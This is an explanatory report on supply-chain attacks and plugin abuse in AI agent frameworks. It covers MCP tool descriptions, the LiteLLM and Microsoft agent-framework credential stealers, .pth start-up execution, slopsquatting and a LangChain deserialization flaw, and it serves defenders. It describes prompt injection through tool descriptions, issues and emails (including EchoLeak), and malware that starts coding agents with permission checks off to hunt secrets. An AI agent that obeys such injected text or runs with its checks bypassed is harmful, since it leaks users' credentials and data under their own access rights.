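# Supply-chain compromise and plugin abuse in AI agent frameworks

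## How an agent is put together and where outsiders can reach it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before it chooses again. Almost all developers start from an agent framework, the library or program that runs the loop, which depends on packages written by other people. Users then add plugins, skills and tool servers, often written by people they do not know.

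A supply-chain compromise is an attack on one of these parts before it reaches the user. For example, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a version with a backdoor. Plugin abuse happens while the agent is running, when an add-on, or text that an add-on fetches, makes the agent act for an attacker. The harm either can do depends on how the parts fit together and whose permissions each one uses.

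### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs the framework to open a file or send an email. Suppose a user types "fix the bug in issue 212". The framework combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool the agent may call, and the output of any earlier steps into one text, which it sends to the model. The model responds with an answer for the user or a proposed call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments (for example, a tool that fetches issues and the number 212). The framework parses the proposed call, asks the user for approval if configured to, and runs the tool. It then appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no call in it.

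The model only proposes actions, and the framework carries them out with the files, network access and keys of the account that started it. The user's request, tool descriptions and web page contents all reach the model in a single input stream. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a review of 116 papers, lists lasting memory among the features that separate agents from plain language models. With such memory, a document that the agent reads and stores today can re-enter that input weeks later, during an unrelated task.

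### Packages, skills, plugins and registries

Companies and volunteers write packages, which are distributed through public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package runs with the full rights of the account that loads it. Some of its code can run even before it is loaded, because npm and pip both let a package execute a script during installation. According to *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026), an essay on how old package-manager weaknesses reappear in agents, these scripts have been the main route for malicious packages for years.

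A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task such as preparing a release. Its author may be a colleague, a company or an unknown account on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons. The instructions go into the assembled text, and the model may act on them with whatever tools it has, even though the instructions themselves have no operating-system permissions. The scripts run with the agent's permissions. A plugin is an installable bundle that can hold skills, commands and tool servers, so a single installation may add several kinds of component. Most of these add-ons are distributed through the same channels as packages, namely npm, PyPI, Rust's crates.io and the marketplaces of particular platforms, and are exposed to the same known problems, such as hijacked maintainer accounts.

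### How MCP connects an agent to tools

Agents usually get outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard and says it has spread faster than its security model has developed. The maintainers' announcement of the July release puts downloads of MCP's main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Download counts include automated builds, so the figure is a better measure of traffic than of users.

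Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application, such as a code editor, that contains the agent. An MCP server offers the tools, and it may be a process on the user's machine or a service across the internet. The host creates a client for each server, and that client connects only to that server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages a client uses to find and call a server's tools. The client sends `tools/list` to request the available tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments, which the host passes to the model. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and one argument, the location. When the model proposes a call, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The server returns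 text, images, audio or structured data, which the host adds to the conversation.

The format specifies where a description goes, but the server chooses the wording. A weather tool's description can therefore tell the model to do something unrelated to the weather and still be valid. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, but a malicious server will ignore this. It is only a recommendation that clients validate results before the model sees them. Human approval is also only recommended, because the specification says a person "should" always be able to refuse a call and uses "must" for obligations.

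A server may also change its list of tools at any time, and should notify clients that have subscribed to changes. Since the specification's 28 July 2026 version, the list has included a limit on how long clients may cache it, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The host controls whether the user is told of a change. The NSA warns that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without fresh approval, and that users are often unaware of this.

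The protocol isolates servers from one another. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server is supposed to receive only the context it needs. This isolation offers limited protection because the model reads the descriptions and outputs of all the servers together, and it writes calls to one server after reading text from another. The standard does not specify how the host arranges that text, according to the Model Context Protocol project's overview. In a March post on tool annotations, the labels a server uses to describe how its tools behave, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) concluded that risk is a property of the session and its particular mix of tools, not of any single server.

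Local and remote servers differ in what they can access. A local server runs as an ordinary program on the user's machine. According to the security vendor Penligent, MCP's security guidance warns that such a server may have direct access to the user's system. Installing one can also be risky. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, pointed out that one-click installation allowed a crafted configuration to run arbitrary commands, and the resulting standard calls for explicit consent first. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and cannot read the user's disk, but it receives the arguments the agent sends and may hold a token for one of the user's accounts. The NSA notes that, with the GitHub MCP server, that token could cover every private and public repository the user can access.

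### Malicious code and malicious text

An attacker who controls one of these parts can put code into it, or text, and the difference decides which defences have any effect.

Malicious code can do harm regardless of what the model does, because the computer executes it directly. An installation script can copy keys off the disk before the agent first starts. One npm package, which *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* describes as the first malicious MCP server found in real use, impersonated the email service Postmark and secretly copied every email to the attacker. The emails leaked even if the model chose the right tool and arguments, so a more careful model would not have prevented the leak.

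Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It can sit in a tool description, a skill, a web page or an email, and it needs no permissions of its own because the agent already has them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, in which a hidden passage in an email led the assistant to leak data using the victim's own access rights.

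Checking a package against the hash of a reviewed copy will catch a swapped file, but not a malicious issue that a stranger writes tomorrow. A filter on the model's input may catch the issue, but an installation script never passes through that filter. Chu's survey formalizes this point. It divides an agent into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack confined to another. The theorem nearly restates the survey's definition of the layers, whose trust boundaries do not overlap, but it is a fair warning against relying on one product to secure an agent. Limits on what the agent's process can read and where it can send data help against both kinds of attack, because they apply after the attack has succeeded.

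Attackers can also combine text and code. Text can induce a coding agent to install a new package, whose installation script then runs. A malicious package can leave instructions in a file that the agent will read later.

### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads defenders, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised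 queries, which send the command and the user's values separately so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and train models to treat them differently. Others build detectors for injected instructions. The NCSC, quoted in The Record, objects that all such methods "overlay a concept of 'instruction' and 'data'" on a technology that has no such distinction. A model's tendency to treat marked passages differently is learned, so even a strong one can fail on wording not used in training.

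The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, proposes an older idea instead, the confused deputy, in which an attacker with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into making a request on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software. The NCSC article argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should work to make an injection less likely and less harmful, and should reconsider the use altogether where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This argument is based on how models work, not on measurements of how often a given model follows injected text. Experiments can measure that rate, and it can be low. On this argument, though, even a low rate is not a guarantee, particularly against an attacker who can try again.

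### A sample agent and its entry points

In an invented example, a small team runs a coding agent on each developer's laptop. The agent's framework comes from PyPI and includes a tool that runs shell commands. The team has installed a text-only review skill and a release skill that also contains a script, both from a public registry. A local MCP server, itself a package, reads and writes files in the project folder. A remote MCP server run by another company connects the agent to the team's issue tracker. The agent deploys test builds with a cloud key stored in a file in the developer's home directory.

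| Entry point | Who controls it | When it can change | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and the packages it depends on | Each package's maintainers, or whoever takes over their accounts | When an install or update brings in a new version | As code: everything the developer's account can, including the cloud key |
| Review skill (text) | Its author | When someone installs, updates or edits it | As text: every tool the agent has, if the model follows it |
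| Release skill (text and script) | Its author | When someone installs, updates or edits it | As code: the developer's whole account. As text: every tool |
| Local file server | The package's maintainers | When someone updates the package | As code: the developer's whole account. As text: every tool |
| Project files that the agent reads | Anyone whose changes enter the project | With any change to the project | As text: every tool |
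| Remote issue-tracker server | The company that operates it | At any moment, with no action by the team | Directly: the data the agent sends and the tracker account. As text: every tool |
| Issues and comments | Anyone who may write in the tracker | At any moment | As text: every tool |

The file server's tools limit the model's requests to one folder, but the server's process can read whatever the developer can, including the key, unless someone has confined it. The remote server cannot open the key file, but a tool description or an issue that arrives through it may lead the model to open the file with the shell tool, which can also send the contents away. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say that an agent with unrestrained shell access is one injected instruction away from leaking data.

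The timing column matters as much as the reach. *Why MCP security is different* contrasts the operator of a remote server, who can change descriptions at will or on a timer, with the publisher of a local server, who must wait for the user to install an update. The user can inspect the changes before installing them, though few people do. Issues and comments are worse still, because the team never installs them and so has no version to review, and their authors may be strangers.

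### Ordinary dependencies and OWASP's ASI04

An ordinary software dependency, such as a library that parses dates, occupies only the first row of the table. It is code, it enters when someone builds or updates the program, and the team can fix it to one exact version. A false or silly description on PyPI has no effect on the program that uses the library. In an agent, that description can matter because agents interpret metadata as instructions, as *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* observes. An agent also takes on part of its supply chain while it runs, through the documents it retrieves and the tools it discovers. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as a shift from build-time artefacts, the files that go into a program before release, to runtime dependencies.

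Agents also install ordinary packages themselves. An agent that runs an install command to fix a broken build probably will not notice a misspelt name or a suspicious line of output that a developer at a terminal might catch. The essay supports this with plausible mechanisms and a few incidents, but it does not measure how often agents miss problems that people would have noticed. Older security practices still apply with little change to the part of the problem that consists of code, so a team that already controls its packages well has a head start.

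The current formal category for these risks is ASI04, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". It is the fourth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published in December 2025 with input from more than 100 contributors. *Angles of Attack*, by disesdi, quotes the definition, which says the vulnerability arises when third parties provide agents, tools and related artefacts that "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". A training page by the security vendor Snyk lists not only libraries and packages but also models and their weights, prompt templates, datasets, plugins, tool definitions, registries and update channels.

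The boundaries of ASI04 are unclear. In the sample agent, a backdoored framework release clearly belongs there, and so does a remote server whose operator has rewritten its tool descriptions. An issue written by a stranger is not a supplied component, so it fits better under ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", which covers instructions that attackers hide in emails and documents. But in January 2026 Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, illustrated ASI04 with a GitHub tool whose output suggests further actions, which the agent then performs with its own credentials. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* identifies scenarios involving package management in all ten of the list's categories. Responders who see only the label ASI04 in an incident report therefore cannot tell whether malicious code ran or a model followed malicious text, which they need to know.

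## Installing and updating framework packages safely

In 2026 attackers put credential stealers into LiteLLM and `agent-framework`, two packages used to build agents. Credential stealers are malware that collects passwords, keys and access tokens. LiteLLM gives Python programs a single interface to many providers' models, and `agent-framework` is Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The malicious versions appeared on PyPI under the projects' own names, so neither attack relied on a misspelt name or an unknown publisher. An installer set to fetch the latest version downloaded them.

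### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM probably began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. On 28 February an automated bot exploited a flaw in one of Trivy's workflows and stole an access token, according to a report by the security vendor Endor Labs, quoted in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026). Aqua, the company behind Trivy, dealt with the visible damage but left some access open. Three weeks later the criminal group TeamPCP used that access to insert malicious code into Trivy.

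In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers say they believe the compromise started with Trivy, which ran in their pipeline, but they were still investigating when they wrote it. A personal blog post, *litellm supply chain attack*, claims more specifically that the pipeline fetched the newest Trivy without pinning a version, and that the poisoned copy read the project's PyPI publishing password from the build machine. Nobody has confirmed that detail, but it fits PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes an API token exposed through an exploited Trivy dependency.

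The attacker then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 had 12 extra lines in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, and they ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran whenever Python started. Paganini reports that the source code on GitHub had none of these additions, so a developer who reviewed the repository before updating would have found nothing wrong. The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that fetched further programs.

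Sources disagree on how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. A press report reposted on longform.social cites the security vendor Sonatype as saying roughly two hours. PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the upload.

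PyPI's figure deserves the most weight, because PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, which makes 40 minutes hard to believe. That would be nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, whereas PyPI puts the normal average for all LiteLLM versions together at about 1,700. Teams searching their own logs should use a wider window than any of these, and LiteLLM says that anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

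The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March to a worm on npm, then to KICS, a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. Two malicious versions of another PyPI package, `telnyx`, followed on 27 March. The campaign spread through stolen credentials. When a credential stealer runs on a package maintainer's machine, it may find the token used to publish that package, which lets the attacker infect the package's users too. Security scanners are attractive targets because they run inside build pipelines, where such tokens are kept. According to daily.dev's *teampcp injects two stage credential stealer into xinference pypi package*, a later stealer in Xinference, another PyPI package, contained a comment crediting TeamPCP, although anyone could have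 written that comment.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November 2026

Microsoft published version 1.26.0 of `agent-framework` on 12 November. Someone uploaded a malicious 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and a malicious 1.26.2 at 21:08. Read (2026) gives these times in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, an analysis for the security vendor Wiz. PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and removed the second after about eight, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The second upload therefore came about two minutes after the first quarantine, which had not removed the attacker's ability to publish.

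Both versions depended on Microsoft's genuine `agent-framework-core` 1.26.0, so the framework worked normally while the stealer ran in the background. Anyone comparing 1.26.1 with earlier releases could have noticed that it came only as a wheel (a ready-to-install archive), without Microsoft's usual source archive and core package of the same version, and that the GitHub repository had no matching tag. In 1.26.2 the attacker restored one of the files changed in 1.26.1 and moved the stealer under new names, so a search for the first version's file names would miss the second.

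Microsoft has not said how the attacker got publishing access. In a company statement of 25 November, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) calls the uploads unauthorised and says the malicious code was never in the repository. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution and had no date for its return. The evidence Read collected suggests that someone built 1.26.1 outside the normal release process and uploaded it directly.

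In an earlier attack, in May 2026, someone used compromised publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of Microsoft's `durabletask` package within 35 minutes, bypassing the build pipeline, according to the security vendor StepSecurity. The November attack clearly resembles this one, but Wiz had not linked them. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* also reports that the public advisory does not attribute the November attack to any known campaign.

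### Why the code runs without an import

An installed Python package can run code even if a developer never imports it, though many developers assume otherwise. It can do this by placing a `.pth` file in `site-packages`, the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Each time Python starts, a standard module named `site` processes the `.pth` files in that folder. These files normally list more folders where Python should look for code, but Python executes any line that begins with `import`, before the user's own program runs.

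LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both malicious versions of `agent-framework` added a `.pth` file, which Python processes at start-up. In `agent-framework` 1.26.2, the file contained a single 23-byte line that loaded the stealer from a separate file. Any Python program in the same environment would start the stealer, including a test runner or a script unrelated to agents. StepSecurity notes that many scanners miss this method because they look for installation scripts, and a `.pth` file is an ordinary feature of the interpreter. Turning off installation scripts does not block it either. Other attackers have used the same method. OSV's vulnerability database entry *MAL-2026-5299* describes a stealer that ran at Python start-up in two versions of `pantheon-agents`.

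LiteLLM and ENTER.CO both suggest running `pip show` to find the installed version, but `pip` is itself a Python program, so running it in an environment with one of these `.pth` files starts the stealer again. It is safer to check for the malware by searching the disk for its file names with an operating-system tool, a method LiteLLM also describes. The names are `litellm_init.pth`, `agent_framework_meta.pth` and `af_runtime_diag.pth`. StepSecurity advises isolating affected machines before anyone runs Python or pip on them, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*.

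### Why attackers want agent developers' machines

An agent needs a key for its model provider, and usually tokens for the code repository, the cloud account and other services it uses. Developers tend to keep these credentials in environment variables or plain files, like the cloud key of the coding agent in the earlier example. LiteLLM collects even more of them in one place, because it passes requests to many model providers and holds the keys for each. Several agent frameworks and tools, including CrewAI, DSPy and OpenHands, depend on LiteLLM, according to *When security scanners become the weapon* by the security vendor Integrity360. A developer may therefore have it installed without having chosen it.

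*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, reports that the LiteLLM stealer took SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The `agent-framework` stealer mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It searched environment variables for names containing strings such as OPENAI, AZURE and AGENT, inspected the environments of up to 300 other running processes, and copied up to 60 credential files (80 in the second version).

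The stealer also requested new credentials. A program running on an Azure machine can request an access token from a local service without a password, because Azure can already identify the machine. Build pipelines on GitHub Actions and Azure DevOps can get tokens in a similar way. The stealer requested Azure tokens for 12 kinds of resource, including storage and the service that holds other secrets. StepSecurity cautions that the code only attempted these requests and that nobody has confirmed it obtained any tokens. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". Even without confirmed theft, the attempt matters for the response because replacing stored passwords and keys does not cancel tokens that a service has already issued.

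### How many machines the agent-framework attack reached

No one has published a count of victims. The available figures give rough bounds, and each measures something different.

Wiz puts normal traffic for `agent-framework` at about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 4.1 a minute. The two versions were available for 31 and 8 minutes, so at that rate they would have been downloaded about 160 times in total. TechRadar arrived at about 150 from a different daily figure. Wiz says only that both versions were gone by 21:30 UTC. If they had been available for the whole 55 minutes from the first upload, the estimate would rise to about 224.

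This estimate assumes that people downloaded the package at its average rate on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when traffic may well be higher. It also counts downloads of all versions, so the 41,000 includes people who had pinned their installation to 1.26.0 and could not have received the malware. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) makes the same point about the monthly total of almost 200,000. For LiteLLM, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. If the same share held for `agent-framework`, about 65 to 80 of the 160 downloads would have been malicious. Downloads also do not match machines one to one, because a build pipeline may download a package many times a day onto temporary machines, while a company's internal mirror may download it once and pass it on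 to hundreds of developers.

The stealer sent its results only to a free public service that records web requests. Wiz's other figure, according to Read, is that this service captured at most 50 requests. This is a better guide than the download count to how much the attacker received, since a download that never sent anything leaked nothing through this channel. It is not a count of victims, because the stealer ran each time Python started and one machine could have sent several requests. Some requests may also have come from researchers, because security firms routinely download new packages and run them. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that when a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during a security evaluation earlier in the year, 15 real systems ran it within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner.

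Wiz also published its analysis on the day of the attack, so the 50 requests may not include later ones from copies that remained installed. A single request could contain the credentials for a company's whole cloud account. The low number is good news for most users of the package, but a team can only find out whether its own machines were affected by checking which versions it installed.

### Lock files, waiting periods and internal mirrors

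A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, including the packages that those packages need. It should also record a hash of each file, a short value computed from the contents that changes if the file changes. An installer that enforces the lock file refuses any package that doesn't match it. PyPI points out that `pip freeze` records versions without hashes, so it does not produce a lock file in this sense.

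Lock files would have stopped both attacks for anyone who installed from one made before the malicious releases. The official LiteLLM Docker image pinned its dependency versions and was unaffected by the March attack. For `agent-framework`, Taylor lists installation without a pinned version among the ways people may have received the malware. *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, claims that lock files would not have helped because the releases came from the real publisher. That is true only for someone who created or updated the lock file while the malicious version was available, because the installer would have recorded the malicious file's hash and checked later downloads against it. A hash can show that a file has not changed since someone recorded its hash, but not that the file was safe at the time. The attackers gave the altered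 LiteLLM package valid internal hashes.

Locked packages don't update automatically, even for security fixes, so someone has to update the lock file regularly and review the changes. Many teams let a bot propose the updates, but Taylor warns that merging such a proposal could also have brought in the malicious `agent-framework`. Tools in the build pipeline need locked versions and reviewed updates too. If the personal account of the LiteLLM attack is right, pinning Trivy to a specific version could have prevented it. PyPI recommends that pipelines refer to outside components by commit hash, because a version tag on GitHub can be moved to different code.

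A waiting period, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. This gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware before the team installs it. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within hours and `agent-framework` within minutes, so a one-day waiting period would have stopped both. On 17 November, an installer with a three-day limit would have chosen version 1.26.0, which was then five days old.

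The installer uv supports this through its `exclude-newer` setting, and PyPI announced a similar relative setting for pip 26.1. PyPI suggests turning it on for the whole machine. That makes particular sense where agents install packages, because the limit then applies to the commands they run, unless they override it.

A waiting period works only if someone else examines the release in the meantime. For LiteLLM, PyPI relied on 13 reports from users, the first of which arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If every user waited three days, fewer people would be able to notice a problem during that time. Automated scanning reduces this concern. Three security firms caught the `agent-framework` releases, though all of them sell such scanning and have a reason to publicise their successes. Malware that stays inactive for a week would still get past a three-day wait.

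The main drawback of a waiting period is that it also delays security fixes, some of which may repair flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The update bots Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default, and a developer can override it for a single package. PyPI therefore advises also using a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities, so that the team knows when to make an exception.

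Larger organisations can also run an internal mirror, a private copy of the registry from which all their machines install. A mirror that holds only approved versions would have stopped both attacks, provided that approval took longer than a few hours. If the mirror automatically fetches whatever a developer requests, it would have passed on the malware and might have kept a copy after PyPI removed the original, which is why Taylor tells users to check internal mirrors and caches. Approval takes staff time and can delay security fixes.

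Depending on fewer packages helps too. Of Microsoft's Python packages for the framework, only the `agent-framework` meta-package, which mainly installs the framework's other parts, was malicious. A team that had listed only the parts it needed would not have installed the stealer.

### Publishing credentials and provenance attestations

Package maintainers can reduce the risk of these attacks for everyone who uses their package. Many projects publish to PyPI with an API token that remains valid until someone cancels it, so a thief can still use it weeks after stealing it. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers instead. Maintainers register their build pipeline with PyPI once. For each release, the pipeline proves its identity and receives a token that soon expires, so maintainers don't need to store a permanent one there.

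If the likely account of the LiteLLM attack is right, this would have removed the credential that the poisoned Trivy stole, but it would not have made the pipeline safe. Malicious code that runs in a job with permission to publish can request a short-lived token and use it at once, much as the `agent-framework` stealer requested Azure tokens. Projects need to keep the publishing step separate from scanners and tests. They can also require a person to approve each release, which PyPI supports for projects on GitHub. Projects also need to prevent strangers from triggering or influencing the pipeline, since a malicious release of the coding agent Cline began with text in a public issue.

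Microsoft has not said how the attacker got in, so it is unknown whether short-lived credentials would have stopped the `agent-framework` attack. The direct upload is consistent with a stolen long-lived token, as in the `durabletask` case, but also with other kinds of account takeover. The drawbacks of short-lived credentials are modest. The project has to publish from a platform PyPI supports (GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build or ActiveState), and a required approval slows urgent fixes. Maintainers also have to cancel their old tokens, or a thief can keep using them. LiteLLM and Telnyx both moved to Trusted Publishers after their compromises.

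Publishing in this way also lets a project attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement that ties the package file's hash to the repository and workflow that built it. A user who knows that a project always publishes from its own GitHub pipeline can reject a release that has no attestation or whose attestation names a different source.

In principle, this check would have caught both attacks, since the evidence in both cases points to direct uploads. But it works only if the project was already publishing attestations, so that a missing one is a warning sign, and if the user's tools check them before installation. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack, so its users had little reason to find a missing attestation suspicious in March. Users also have to decide which source to expect for each package and what to do about projects that publish no attestations.

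An attestation proves where a package came from, not that it is safe, so it doesn't protect users when an attacker gets inside the publishing pipeline. Shai-Hulud is a family of credential stealers that use stolen tokens to infect further packages, and some of its 2026 packages reportedly carried valid attestations. An attacker can obtain one without forging anything. According to daily.dev's *elementary data compromised on pypi and ghcr*, the attacker who compromised the `elementary-data` package exploited a flaw in the project's workflow, created a release commit with the workflow's own token and triggered the real publishing pipeline without touching the main branch. An attestation for that release would correctly record that the project's pipeline had built it.

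A waiting period or an existing lock file protects against a malicious package even if it has a valid attestation, because neither depends on who built the release. These two measures are the best place to start for a team with limited time, because they require no action from the package's maintainers and would have stopped both the LiteLLM and the `agent-framework` releases.

### Malware that uses AI tools on the victim's machine

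Malicious code running on a developer's machine can also use the agents installed there. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript, on npm. The installation script looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks turned off and prompted it to search the disk for wallets, keys and other secrets. The script then uploaded the results to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

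The malware could have searched the disk without an agent, but the agent let the attacker describe a flexible search in plain English and have it carried out by a program the developer had installed and trusted. Security software that looks for suspicious code may not recognise such instructions as dangerous. The malicious versions of Nx arrived as new releases, so the usual protection of a lock file or a waiting period would have worked against them.

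In June 2026, an attacker used a contributor account that had been involved in the `durabletask` compromise to add configuration files to the project's GitHub repository. StepSecurity reported that these files ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. The attack did not involve installing a package, so neither a lock file nor a mirror would have prevented it. Developers should be as cautious about opening an unfamiliar or recently changed repository as they would be about running a program from it, and should preferably open it on a machine or in a container without valuable credentials.

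Attackers have also started to add text to malicious packages to make AI-based security tools refuse to analyse them. Corgea's vulnerability record *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)*, which attributes pyphetools to TeamPCP and the Shai-Hulud campaign, mentions a related package whose code contains text about weapons of mass destruction for this purpose. A team that uses such a tool should therefore treat a refusal as a warning and have a person review the package.

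### Package names that a model invents

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If an attacker registers the invented name first, the next person or agent that follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, named this attack slopsquatting in April 2025.

The attack works only if models invent the same name repeatedly, and at least some names do recur. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models recommended a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. A real command has that name, but it comes from a package with a different name. Lanyado registered an empty package under the invented name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably account for some of these, but a research project at Alibaba also included the name in its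 installation instructions.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) found that 19.7 per cent of the packages recommended by the models it tested did not exist. The average was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones, and the models invented more than 205,000 different package names. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are a poor estimate for a current coding agent.

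In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Gehani and Malik (2026) had three coding agents write software projects and list the packages each project needed. Only 68.3 per cent of the projects ran in a clean environment with the agent's own list. The agents left out packages that their code used and listed others that it did not. These results show that an agent's list of dependencies needs checking before anyone installs from it, though they do not measure how often agents invent package names.

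No slopsquatting attack outside of experiments was publicly known by July 2026, but the risk is clear for agents that install packages by themselves. When an agent requests a package that does not exist, it gets an error and tries something else. Once an attacker has registered that name, the same request succeeds without an error for the agent to react to.

Only some defences against a hijacked release also work when an attacker registers a package name that a model invented. A lock file protects the packages already in it, but the invented name enters as a new dependency. A waiting period blocks newly registered packages, but an attacker can register the name and wait until the period has passed. An attestation doesn't help because it would correctly identify the attacker's own repository as the source. An internal mirror of approved packages stops the attack because the invented name is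 not in it, so the installation fails. Teams without a mirror can require a person to approve every dependency that is new to the project. That person should find the package through the official documentation of the software it claims to belong to, since asking the model that suggested the name may well produce a false confirmation.

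## Finding and closing flaws in the framework's own code

A framework can be dangerous even when every package in it is genuine, because its developers may have written a function that treats outside data as part of the program. All kinds of software have flaws like this, but an agent framework handles a lot of model output, which can be influenced by anyone whose text the model reads. Lock files and waiting periods don't help, because the flaw is in the release that the maintainers meant to publish. A lock file can even keep a vulnerable version in place after a fix is available.

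Serious cases have involved functions that load stored data, web interfaces that run code, and settings that start programs.

### Stored data that turns back into program objects

Frameworks often save a conversation history or event log and load it again later. To save it, the program serialises its objects, turning them into text or bytes. To load it, the program deserialises that data, rebuilding the objects. Many classes run code as soon as a program creates an object from them, for example to open a network connection. An attacker who can write part of the stored data may therefore be able to choose which objects the program builds and what they do.

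LangChain, a widely used Python framework, saves its objects as dictionaries (sets of named values) with a reserved key, `lc`. Its loading functions treat any dictionary containing that key as a LangChain object. Ordinary data can contain the same key, but the saving functions, `dumps()` and `dumpd()`, did not wrap such dictionaries to mark them as plain data. LangChain's maintainers disclosed the flaw in December 2025 as CVE-2025-68664 and rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) reproduces their advisory.

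The flaw had been in the code for two and a half years, according to Cyata (2025), the security vendor whose researcher reported it. The mistake was a missing step in the code that saves data, while an auditor worried about unsafe loading would naturally examine the code that loads it.

According to the maintainers, attackers are most likely to reach the vulnerable functions through the model's response. For example, an agent might read a web page containing a prompt injection that leads the model to include a dictionary with the `lc` key in its response. The dictionary ends up in `additional_kwargs` or `response_metadata`, two separate fields where LangChain keeps some parts of a response. If the application uses one of LangChain's older functions for streaming events, that function saves the response without wrapping the dictionary and then loads it again. The loader then treats the attacker's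 dictionary as a LangChain object.

One type of LangChain object stands for a secret. When LangChain loaded such an object, it substituted the value of whichever environment variable the object named, which could be an API key. This feature was on by default before the fix. The attacker still has to get the value out, which is easy if the application shows them the loaded messages. Cyata also found a way that works for an attacker who sees no replies. LangChain's connector to Amazon's Bedrock model service sent a web request as soon as the loader built the connector, and the stored data could set both the request's destination and the secret sent with it.

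Cyata did not manage to run code through loading alone. The loader could build a prompt template in Jinja2, a format that can execute Python, but the code would run only if the application later filled in the template. The confirmed harm is therefore theft of credentials. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), has a second severity rating, which is lower at 8.2 because it assumes that the damage stays within the affected program. For an agent that holds keys to other services, the maintainers' 9.3 seems more realistic. Neither LangChain nor Cyata reported a real attack.

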